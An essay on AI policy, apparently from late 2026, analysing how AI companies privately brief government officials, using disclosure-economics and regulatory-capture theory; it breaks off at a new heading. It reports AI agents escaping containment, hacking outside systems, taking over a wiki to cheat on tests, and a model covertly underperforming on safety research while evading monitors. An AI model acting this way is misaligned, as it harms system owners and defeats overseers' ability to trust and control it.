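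The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception. KQED interpreted this exception as covering ExploitGym, but Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception arguably does not apply.

The hardest element to prove is that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought that a breach with limited financial harm was too remote from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that the law addresses. One could answer that the agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, which are both in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. But the attack was small, and almost any more capable model could cause greater harm than its predecessor. The breach probably still falls short of the standard, but by less than it seemed to in July.

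California's Office of Emergency Services took the same view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before the outside investigators published their evidence of concealment. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation, so California may yet revisit the question. The public could not have seen a formal report, but the governor and members of the legislature would have received its contents, possibly with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025).

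The European reporting duty is the most likely to have applied. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, so a report on a serious cybersecurity breach would have been due by July 25, five days after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. The Next Web considers it unclear whether the duty applies, because OpenAI says the model behind most of the attack was never on the market. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model whose agents also ran code on Hugging Face's servers, although OpenAI was testing it without its usual safeguards. The European Commission's AI Office does not publish the reports it receives, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

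In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or testing and to conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, it asked Congress to require written notice when a model circumvents security controls. The Hugging Face breach fits the conduct described in both requests.

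### Victims, regulators and political officials

In another disclosure on Friday, September 25, OpenAI said its agents had used two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, and data from the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found no sign that the agents used SEC credentials, reached nonpublic information or changed anything. A spokesperson said the company notifies organizations when it identifies potential effects on their systems, adding that a notice does not necessarily mean a security incident and may only point out a weakness the owner would want to fix. Within hours OpenAI also paused training of its latest models, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

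In these notices, the government was a party affected by the agents' behavior. The SEC was involved as the owner of two websites, not as a financial regulator. An affected party needs practical details, such as which pages or accounts the agents used, when, and through what weakness, so that it can change passwords and search its own logs. When OpenAI called Hugging Face on July 20, for example, the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that they were investigating the same attack. Unlike Kratsios, Hugging Face could check what OpenAI said against its own evidence.

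A regulator needs a fuller account of the cause, including the failures inside the company, and the power to demand more information. A regulator can also compare reports from different developers and penalize late or false ones. No American regulator clearly had that role in either episode. The congressional letters were partly an attempt to make up for this, but the members of Congress who sent them could not enforce the deadlines they set.

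A political official can do things that neither a victim nor a regulator can, such as bringing several agencies together, pressing a company to delay a release or changing national policy. To make these decisions, the official needs to know whether the developer still controls its models more than they need technical detail about one website. If the company's first account proves wrong, no law requires the company to send the official a correction.

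Telling one of these three does not inform the others. Briefing a White House adviser would not have helped Hugging Face protect itself. A notice to the SEC's web staff might never reach Kratsios, and the SEC would not learn from it about activity at other agencies. The research lab Transluce reported on September 25 that agents apparently from OpenAI had made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack an Education Department website. It also found rogue activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at several state governments, though it could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. The Education Department said it had found no effect on its website or databases, and OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings. If a company sends separate notices to a dozen agencies, someone in the government has to collect them before anyone there can see a pattern.

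OpenAI's plans for future incidents are clearer about notifying victims than about notifying governments. In its technical report, the company promised to settle who decides on pausing work, isolating systems and "affected-party notifications where appropriate", but the list does not mention notifying regulators or political officials. The Commerce Department could be all three kinds of recipient. It owns websites that agents may have probed, Lutnick runs it, and it houses CAISI, the nearest thing the federal government has to an AI regulator. An email to the department's webmaster would satisfy a promise to notify affected parties, even if neither CAISI nor Lutnick heard about the incident.

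## Why companies tell officials some things and not others

The published accounts of the briefings on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 cover the models' capabilities but not their misbehavior. Executives may have thought hacking was more urgent. They may also have preferred to talk about capabilities rather than misbehavior. Economists have studied such choices about what to disclose since about 1980, usually with highly simplified models of sellers or managers. These economic models help show what an official needs to know about a caller to learn anything from a call, or from not getting one.

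### When an official can infer the bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a shopper with a closed box that could hold zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can say as little as they like, but cannot lie. If the seller says there are at least six apples, the shopper should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the shopper should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even when it is low.

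Milgrom (1981) proved much the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for what he called persuasion games. One of his examples was a regulated firm that tries to influence a regulator by choosing which data to provide. If the regulator can detect that the firm is withholding data, the regulator assumes the missing data are very unfavorable, so the firm discloses everything.

The same reasoning would apply to a frontier model. Suppose a model is equally likely to have a safety score of 0, 50 or 100, and the official knows the company has found out which. The company wants the official's estimate to be as high as possible, so a company with a 100 will show it. Silence then implies a score of 0 or 50, which averages 25, so a company with a 50 does better to show its score too. Only a company with a 0 has any reason to stay silent. The official can work this out, so in this case he or she would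 learn the score without a reporting law.

This result depends on demanding conditions. The official must know that the company has the evidence and must assume the worst if the company doesn't share it. The company must also be unable to lie, which the federal law on false statements only partly ensures.

The official also needs claims that someone can check. Grossman contrasted a seller who promises ten oranges, which the buyer can count, with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. If an executive says that an agent first got onto the internet on May 26, someone can check the date against the company's logs. A claim such as "Our safeguards are very strong" is harder to check, like the doctor's.

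An official can also take in only a few results during a phone call. Milgrom showed that when a buyer can absorb only a limited number of facts, the seller may report only the most favorable ones. A company can then make the same model look better by running more tests. If a mediocre model's score on each safety test is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, a company that runs 20 tests will typically have three best scores of about 95, 90 and 86. With only four tests, the best three would be about 80, 60 and 40.

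The buyer in Milgrom's model isn't fooled, because the buyer knows how many facts exist and assumes that the missing ones are no better than the worst one reported. A cabinet secretary who hears three good results can't reason this way without first asking how many tests the company ran.

### When silence is ambiguous

Everyone knows that the apple seller has counted the apples, but an official often doesn't know whether a company has tested a model for deception, and a company that found nothing cannot easily prove it. Milgrom suggested studying this problem but did not pursue it. Dye (1985) took it up in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* to explain why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the company's share price but not its future earnings. Dye argued that investors cannot distinguish a manager who is hiding bad news from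 one who has no news.

This example uses the same three values for a model's safety, but the company has a finding only half the time. Of six typical companies, three have no finding, one has a 0, one has a 50 and one has a 100. If companies hide only a 0, four of the six stay silent. The three without findings have models with an average value of 50, and the fourth has a model with a value of 0. The official should therefore value a silent company's model at 150 ÷ 4, or 37.5. The company with the 0 benefits from hiding it, because the official values its model at 37.5 instead of 0. The company with the 50 still discloses its finding, since 50 is better than 37.5.

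A company gains less by hiding a finding when officials think it more likely to have one. If nine in ten companies have a finding, then of 30 typical companies, three have no finding and nine have a finding of 0. The official should value a silent company's model at 150 ÷ 12, or 12.5. If *p* is the chance that a company has a finding, the official should value a silent company's model at 150(1 − *p*) ÷ (3 − 2*p*).

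| Chance that the company has a finding | Value the official should put on a silent company's model | Chance that a silent company is hiding a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.2 | 4% |
| 50% | 37.5 | 25% |
| 90% | 12.5 | 75% |
| 99% | 1.5 | 97% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The last row is Grossman's and Milgrom's case. In every other row, a company with a 0 gains by hiding it.

The official in this example is right on average but wrong about individual companies. When the chance is 50%, the official overrates the company hiding a 0 by 37.5 points and underrates the three with nothing to report by an average of 12.5 points each. These three are underrated because the other company hides its finding, so they would benefit if they could prove that they had nothing to report. A more trusting official, who takes silence to mean that there is nothing to report, would value all four companies at 50, and the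 company hiding the 0 would gain more.

An official can therefore learn something from knowing that a test took place, even without the result. Officials have reason to expect that companies know a good deal. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in a public letter that AI companies had a lot of unpublished information about the risks of their systems and only weak obligations to share it with governments (Burga 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*).

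A company also decides what its staff study, and if it never commissions a study, it can truthfully tell an official that it has no results. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025 after complaining internally that the economic research team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relied on sources who spoke to WIRED. Some of those sources said the company had grown reluctant to publish work on job losses and other economic harms. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded the team's work. The dispute is about publishing economic research, so it is only indirect evidence about safety tests.

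### The wiki incident

OpenAI's conduct in the summer and autumn of 2026 fits Dye's model fairly well. On September 5, the company acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as makeshift message boards. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), the statement followed the news agency's report on a swarm of OpenAI agents that had taken over a communally edited German site earlier in the year and used it as a base for cheating on tests and other rogue behavior.

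Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the swarm for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, which doesn't fully answer a complaint about executives. It also did not say in its statement when it had learned of the incident. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote in a September 9 letter to Sam Altman, published by the senator's office, that researchers who investigated the takeover believed OpenAI had learned of it by June and had taken steps to cut off access. If they are right, OpenAI knew about the wiki when it reportedly briefed the administration on the Hugging Face breach in July. It is unclear whether the briefing covered the wiki.

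Before the July breach, few officials would have expected OpenAI to have a serious finding of this kind, so it risked little by saying nothing. That changed over the following weeks. In late July, sources told Reuters about further cases in which OpenAI had failed to contain its agents, according to the Israeli outlet CTech. One source said the cases were limited in scope and believed that no agent had left OpenAI's own network. The company said it was reviewing "broader activity from our models". In October, Altman said that OpenAI would disclose more incidents but that none was as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

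Dye's model would predict this change, because disclosure becomes more attractive once listeners expect a company to have more findings. Pressure from Congress and reporters could also explain it. Grossman's shopper would distrust Altman's assurance and assume that the worst remaining incident was almost as severe as the Hugging Face breach. That may be unfair to OpenAI, since a company still reviewing its logs may not know how bad the remaining incidents are.

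Fortune also reported OpenAI's argument that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing unintended behavior. The argument is reasonable, though convenient for a company that has just disclosed something late. Without a standard, silence may mean that nothing happened, that the company didn't notice, or that it thought the event too minor to mention. OpenAI may have considered the wiki incident minor, since it thought the incident resembled cases it had already disclosed.

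### Secrets that would help a rival

A company may also stay silent because an honest account would be expensive. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) extended the theory to managers who hold both information that would cost the company money if released, for example by helping a competitor, and information that would not. Holding both kinds helps explain why managers disclose selectively.

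An account of why a model deceived its evaluators might reveal how the company trained it, so the company would have good reason not to publish it even if the failure were not very embarrassing. Telling one official is much safer if the official doesn't repeat it. A private briefing can therefore include facts that a system card would leave out, which is one of the better arguments for such briefings. But Dye's earlier argument still applies to the official. A company that fears the official's reaction more than a competitor's can stay silent in private too, and the official won't know why.

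### Claims that an official cannot check

In the models so far, a company can withhold evidence but cannot invent it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) instead models a speaker who can say anything without penalty and a listener who cannot check it. The listener can still learn from the speaker's claims, but only which broad range the truth falls in. The ranges become narrower, and the claims more useful, as the two sides' interests become more alike.

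In a standard version of their model, an AI model's danger lies anywhere between 0 and 100, and the official wants to respond with equal strength. The company wants a response 10 points milder than the official does. If the official believed exact figures, the company would always subtract 10, so the official shouldn't believe them. At best, the company can convey one of two messages, "below 70" or "above 70". The official responds at the middle of the range, with a strength of 35 or 85. A company whose model is at exactly 70 wants a response of 60, halfway between 35 and 85, so it doesn't care which message it sends. Companies with safer models prefer to send the lower message and those with more dangerous models prefer the higher one, so neither has a reason to mislead.

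If the company and the official were only 2 points apart, the company could credibly distinguish five levels of danger. If they were 25 or more points apart, it could convey nothing.

This gives companies an innocent reason to call sympathetic officials. In the spring, Anthropic could expect a more useful conversation about Mythos with Scott Bessent, who was worried about banks, than with Pete Hegseth, who was trying to exclude the company from government work. It could also expect Bessent to be friendlier, and an outsider who knows only that the call took place cannot tell which reason mattered more.

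Outsiders cannot check many claims about unreleased models. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman cautioned against projecting "all sorts of things" onto the Hugging Face breach and pointed instead to OpenAI's rapid progress. Outsiders could examine at least part of the breach, but they have much more trouble measuring progress on models they cannot use.

A knowing lie to an official, even on an informal call, can be a crime. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers situations like this, in which a speaker can lie but faces consequences for it. Speakers in these situations typically exaggerate, and listeners who understand this discount what they hear. But officials can discount a claim correctly only if they know whether the caller wants the model to look safe or dangerous.

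### When rivals also call

One remedy is for officials to listen to several parties with different interests. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts examined the common belief that competition between such parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the listener is sophisticated and well informed about the issues and what each party wants, but is generally not enough if the listener isn't.

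An important exception, as Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize it, is that all the facts come out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. A developer wants officials to know when its frontier model is safe, and a competitor may want them to know when it is dangerous. An official who hears from both should therefore learn the truth, even without much expertise.

In practice, the competitor must also have the evidence, and no competitor could have read the logs of OpenAI's research prototype. The official must also know which outcome each caller wants, and Amazon's mixed interests in Anthropic made that difficult.

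The exception also fails when every company has the same problem. In July, OpenAI was dealing with several failures to contain its agents, and Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken out of test environments. If most developers find that their models can escape test environments, each may prefer that officials not ask about the subject, because complaining about a competitor's containment failures invites questions about its own. Officials are therefore more likely to hear from competitors about a weakness in one company's product than about a weakness across the industry, even though the second could be more serious.

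### What a company can gain from alarm

A company may sometimes want officials to think its model is dangerous. Alarmed officials may support rules that burden its competitors more than the company itself. They may also buy its products for protection or treat it as the expert to consult. After Anthropic's warnings about Mythos, the government reportedly asked banks to use the model to search for weaknesses in their systems, so the warnings were also effective advertising, whether or not Anthropic intended that.

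A company that wants alarm would do the reverse of the earlier examples, publishing the 0 and hiding the 100. If it has a finding half the time, the official should value a silent company's model at 62.5, above the average of 50. If the official has no idea which motive a company has, the two effects cancel out and the official learns nothing from silence, so they value the model at 50. A company that hides a 0 to avoid alarm then gains 50 points, even when the official reasons perfectly.

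Warnings also lose force when a company wants a stronger response than the official does. In the version of Sobel and Crawford's model above, if the company wants a response 10 points stronger, the dividing line moves from 70 to 30. A warning then means only that the danger is above 30, so the official responds with a strength of 65 instead of 85. Reassurance from this company means that the danger is below 30, which is much more informative than reassurance from a company that always wants to seem safe.

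In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of frightening people to obtain rules that would suit it at the expense of start-ups. He wrote that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", a charge that eWeek repeated in its account of Dario Amodei's warnings about job losses.

Amodei replied in a public statement that month that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had supported the exemption for smaller developers in California's SB 53. A year later, Altman told Politico that it would be "a completely unacceptable trade-off" for one lab to hold AI and share out the gains. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point in response, saying that the company's proposed rules would apply only to frontier models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should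 accept some harm from AI"*).

In its replies, Anthropic answers the complaint about start-ups fairly well, though SB 53 does require smaller developers of frontier models to report incidents. The company says less about large competitors. A rule that applies to every frontier developer could still favor Anthropic if Anthropic already does most of what the rule requires. But the rule would bind Anthropic too, and Sacks's charge included no direct evidence of the company's intent.

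The charge was about public warnings and state regulation, and it came months before the Mythos briefings, which are a better test of whether Anthropic exaggerates in private. What is known of those briefings mostly favors the company. OpenAI reportedly matched the model's hacking ability within about a month, and even Sacks accepted that this warning was largely real. A company can still profit from a true warning, so this doesn't settle what motivated Anthropic. But for an official deciding how to respond, the warning's accuracy matters more than the company's motive.

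Alarming officials also turned out to be risky. Anthropic had done more than anyone to persuade officials that a model like Mythos could threaten national security, and in June those officials treated a modest jailbreak of Fable as an emergency. They also restricted GPT-5.6, so the alarm burdened a competitor too, but only after it had harmed Anthropic more.

An official who tries to judge a caller's motive from the company's public positions may find mixed evidence. Altman told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits, though not the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control. This suggests that OpenAI would prefer a milder response than Anthropic would. But when Amodei proposed in September that the industry slow the improvement of its models, Altman supported the proposal the same day and offered outside testers the same access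 as staff.

A company can also want officials to be alarmed about one subject and calm about another. It is frightening to learn that a model can break into banks or that it deceived its own developer, but the first finding also shows that the model is powerful and that its developer was responsible enough to warn people, while the second suggests that the developer isn't fully in control. Both motives therefore make it easier to call an official about a dangerous capability than about misbehavior. The accounts of the Mythos and GPT-5.6 briefings fit this explanation, but these are only two cases, and the people who described them to reporters may have left things out.

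### When companies publish bad news about themselves

Companies sometimes publish embarrassing findings, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in two of their reports from the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

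Anthropic could have blamed the misconfiguration alone, but it also judged the models' behavior misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to conceal what they did.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is arguably more embarrassing. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while helping with some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the work appeared to be safety research and about 16% when it appeared to be aimed at making models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed the behavior and that it had not found the exact cause. According to Blumenthal's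 letter, the company had already acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor and more prone to evading monitoring.

The two reports differ in how likely the facts were to come out anyway. The organizations whose systems Claude entered could have discovered the break-ins and gone public, and British government testers had reported a separate incident. Anthropic also made its first disclosure in late July, when the Hugging Face breach had already led reporters and officials to look for similar cases. Grossman and Milgrom would expect even a company that cared only about its image to disclose in these circumstances.

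OpenAI had less to fear from staying silent, because outside researchers might eventually have noticed that Astra did worse on safety work but could not have known that OpenAI's own monitors had missed it. The November report is therefore better evidence of candor, though it may also have served the company's interests. A reputation for honesty helps when lawmakers are investigating, and evidence that monitoring fails supports the slowdown Altman had endorsed.

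Reports like these probably make private briefings somewhat more honest. A company that expects to publish a finding gains little by giving an official a softer version, because the official's staff can later compare it with the published one. But months may pass between a briefing and publication, and an official may approve a release or drop a restriction in that time. Neither report shows whether anyone told a political official about these findings before publication, or in what terms.

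A mildly embarrassing report cannot show an official whether the company is holding back something worse. In Dye's example, a company with a result of 50 discloses it and a company with a result of 0 stays silent. An official could therefore get the same report from a company that discloses everything and from one that hides only its worst results, and could tell them apart only by learning what else each company had found.

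## Capture, leaks and inside information

An official who cannot check what a company says has to decide how far to trust it. Over many briefings, that trust can turn into capture, meaning that the official serves the interests of the company they oversee, in this case because they depend on it for information or access. Private briefings can also do harm if the official repeats what the company said or uses it to trade securities.

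### Relying on companies for the facts

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the best-known account of capture. It describes how an industry gets favorable rules by offering politicians votes and money. Later scholars described how officials can come to share an industry's view without receiving anything in return.

*Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2014), by political scientist Nolan McCarty, models an agency that regulates something it doesn't fully understand. Learning about the subject independently is difficult, so the agency relies on the firms it regulates, and its policy moves toward what they want. The problem is worst when the subject is complex and the agency has little expertise of its own. An unreleased AI model is close to an extreme case, because often nobody outside the company has used it.

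Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes a different route to capture, in which companies can send an agency more technical material than its staff or public-interest groups can get through. A ten-minute phone call contains too little information rather than too much, but in both cases the company largely decides which facts the official notices.

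*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), by the legal scholar James Kwak, examines how bank regulators thought before the 2008 crash. Kwak argued that regulators tend to favor the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. A White House adviser who wants America to win the AI race, admires a chief executive and has the executive's phone number is open to all three influences. The adviser may be sincere, which makes this kind of capture hard to tell apart from being persuaded by a good argument.

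Officials who depend on a company for information also have a reason to be lenient with it. Suppose a company voluntarily tells an official about four serious failures a year, and would stop if the official reacted harshly to one of them. An official who reacts harshly to a moderate failure could lose a year of warnings, possibly including one about a much worse failure. Letting the moderate failure pass is defensible each time, but an official who always does so no longer restrains the company.

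Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the 2014 book containing McCarty's and Kwak's chapters, set a demanding standard for proving capture: a critic must show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and worked for it. Nothing published about the 2026 briefings meets that standard. The best candidate is the president's June order, which provides for tests of hacking but not of deception. Companies had reportedly briefed officials about hacking, so McCarty's theory would predict this. But officials had good reasons to worry about hacking, and there is no evidence that a company asked them to leave deception out. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) made a general charge that the administration's "susceptibility to outside interests" had undermined trust in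 its oversight of AI, but made no finding about any briefing.

The shutdown of Fable is good evidence that Anthropic had not captured officials, since captured officials would probably not have forced its newest models offline three days after launch. It is weaker evidence that officials can do without companies' help, because they acted after a warning from Amazon and may have been relying on that company even as they treated Anthropic harshly.

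Turnover has probably weakened the personal ties that Kwak described. According to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, Susie Wiles had been the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months before she lost the chief of staff's job. In June, Axios reported that Thomas Lind, the head of policy for National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, also planned to leave, which would take more technical expertise out of the administration. But newcomers need more explained to them, and fewer experienced people are left to explain it.

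### The government's own testers

A cabinet secretary with good testers depends less on the caller, because the testers can test the model themselves and report whether the caller's account is right. During 2026 the administration weakened CAISI and brought it closer to the political officials who take the calls.

In April the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says observers attribute this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months.

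Amrith Ramkumar reported the pause in the center's publications in The Wall Street Journal on June 9 (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). According to Gizmodo's summary, the Journal's unnamed sources said Cairncross was among the officials who ordered the pause, which would last while they carried out the June order. The officials feared people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center could keep testing and share its results within the government. Some officials complained that the June order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

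Fear of misuse justifies withholding dangerous details, but it is a poor reason to withhold every report. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces a June 30 letter in which Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He pointed out that the center's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. The center was still not publishing in early November, three months after the White House finished the testing framework that the order called for.

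The halt also makes the public more dependent on companies. When Fable returned, Anthropic announced that CAISI's researchers thought highly of its safeguards. Without a report from CAISI, people had to rely on Anthropic's account of what the government had concluded about Anthropic's own product.

In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

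The Associated Press reported on November 8, in a story ABC News carried, that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That request may have been this plan in practice or something separate. The story did not name the office, and its two sources, both former officials, wanted anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. Cairncross left the government that month, so at least one of the plan's two intended supervisors is gone.

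Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money, which would matter because its budget is so small. The move could also let an adviser who has just heard an alarming account from a chief executive ask a tester about it within the hour.

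But the same adviser would be among the first to see the testers' findings and could influence who else sees them. Because the arrangement is informal, there is no published rule on who may change a finding. Testers may also hesitate to contradict an assurance that their new boss recently accepted from a company. If the center still published its reports, outsiders could at least compare them with companies' claims and ask about discrepancies.

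OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in the week before the Journal's story, which fits badly with the idea that companies want weak testers. A company may prefer skilled federal testers to state regulators, or want a credible office to vouch for its models, but neither motive requires it to keep officials ignorant.

### What officials can grant or refuse

Officials also have leverage over companies. In *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987), Fred McChesney argued that politicians can profit by threatening to impose costs on an industry and then accepting favors for holding back. There is no evidence that officials have demanded favors from AI companies over a briefing. But officials control whether companies are free to choose who can use a new model, a freedom the companies badly need.

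By early May the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In June officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, and a source told Axios that this was happening with "models of that caliber." In July, CNBC reported that the government would have to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, the programs through which the companies share models that are good at hacking. CNBC's source said the White House would approve the lists through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software flaws.

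A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases" and that taking part is voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* describes this as hard to reconcile with the events of June. The denial could still be literally true, since approving a model's users is different from approving its release. But the difference is small for a company with a restricted model, because nobody can use the model if no users are approved.

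The June order calls the organizations that get early access "trusted partners". The status is valuable because a bank can repair its systems before hackers get a similar model, and a security company can build a better product than competitors who have to wait. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Yet when officials finished the unpublished framework in August, the public and much of the industry didn't know who the partners were, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear whether any foreign government could qualify.

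A secret list gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with whoever keeps it. A company that fails to get on the list cannot tell whether it missed a security requirement, annoyed an official or came too late. Outsiders have had little success finding out more. The Office of the National Cyber Director declined to give key documents about the AI testing framework to the group that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

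Officials have also tried to influence which other governments see a model. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Its sources were a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Neither company immediately commented, and it is unclear whether they agreed.

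That is a reasonable aim if a model can find flaws in American networks, since each additional organization with access raises the risk of theft. But Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable before launch. If its staff have to wait, political officials in Washington may decide what to do about a model before any other government has examined it. A second group of testers is most useful before that decision, when it can still contradict the company or the Americans.

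Giving officials power over a product's release probably makes private briefings more frequent but less candid. A company that needs approval has to talk to officials early and often, but each admission of misbehavior could delay its product. The Food and Drug Administration has more power over drug companies than the White House has over AI developers, yet it still receives a great deal of bad news about drugs, partly because the law requires companies to submit their trial results. White House advisers have much of the same power to delay a product, but no right to see the evidence.

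### How quickly private talks reach the press

Several of the private conversations of 2026 did not stay private for long.

| Conversation | Press account | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Jassy's calls about Fable, June 11 | Axios had named Amazon and Bessent by June 18 | 7 days |
| Sam Altman's talk with Howard Lutnick about GPT-5.6, June 24 | Axios, June 25 | 1 day |
| Kratsios's briefing on the OpenAI agent, July 20 or later | Rozen, July 23 | 3 days |
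| Officials' presentation of the framework to companies, August 4 | Axios, August 4 | Less than a day |

The sources were mostly anonymous, and some may have worked for the companies. Either way, a chief executive now has to assume that a reporter may hear about a call to a cabinet secretary within days. This weakens one of the better arguments for private briefings, that a company can tell one official things it could not safely publish. Executives can also brief an official in the hope that the news will leak without their names on it.

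The Trade Secrets Act gives companies some protection. Federal employees who disclose a company's confidential business information without authorization can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year, but prosecutions are rare. David Pozen argued in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) that the government punishes few leakers partly because its own leaders find leaks useful.

The most dangerous leaks would reveal a technical weakness, such as the wording of a jailbreak that the developer hasn't fixed. Press accounts of the June calls described Amazon's method only in general terms. Anthropic had cut off every Fable user by the night of June 12, so a more detailed leak after that would have helped attackers only if the method worked on other models. A detailed leak about a model still in use could do real damage within hours.

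Other leaks serve a faction. In its June 18 account of who was running AI policy, Axios quoted a senior administration official's praise for Lutnick: "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem." Another source called Bessent "the more reasonable actor" compared with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The article also gave both sides of the quarrel between Bessent and Cairncross, though a White House spokesperson said on the record that the two were working closely together. Such remarks can be true, but people often make them to help an ally or hurt a rival. An official who knows about a company's failure can likewise leak it to a reporter to undermine a colleague who wants to approve the company's model.

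Readers can protect themselves somewhat by looking for facts that opposing sources agree on. People close to Amazon and people in the administration both said that Amazon had warned the government about Fable, so that claim is fairly reliable. The rival accounts of officials' talks with Anthropic on June 12 are less reliable, because each made the side that gave it look good.

Some leaks inform the public when no official will. For example, the administration did not announce that CAISI, its own testing center, had stopped publishing. The Journal reported it from anonymous sources, and three weeks later Budd, a senator from the president's own party, relied on that report to question the White House. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites the article in its first footnote. Much of what the public knows about the August framework and the request about British testers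 also came from leaks.

These leaks have done more good than harm, because they mostly revealed decisions rather than methods of attack, but they are a poor basis for oversight. Reporters usually get a few sentences and seldom a document, and the source chooses when to leak. If a company admits something serious in a routine briefing and the official does nothing, the briefing will leak only if someone involved has a reason to be angry.

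The Whistleblower Protection Act also excludes political appointees in policymaking jobs, who hear most private briefings. It can protect a career tester who gives the press evidence of wrongdoing or of a serious danger to public safety. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal whom the government had fired for telling a reporter about plans to cut security on flights. But the act doesn't protect disclosures that a statute specifically forbids, so it probably wouldn't cover a tester who passed on a company's trade secrets.

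### Trading on a briefing

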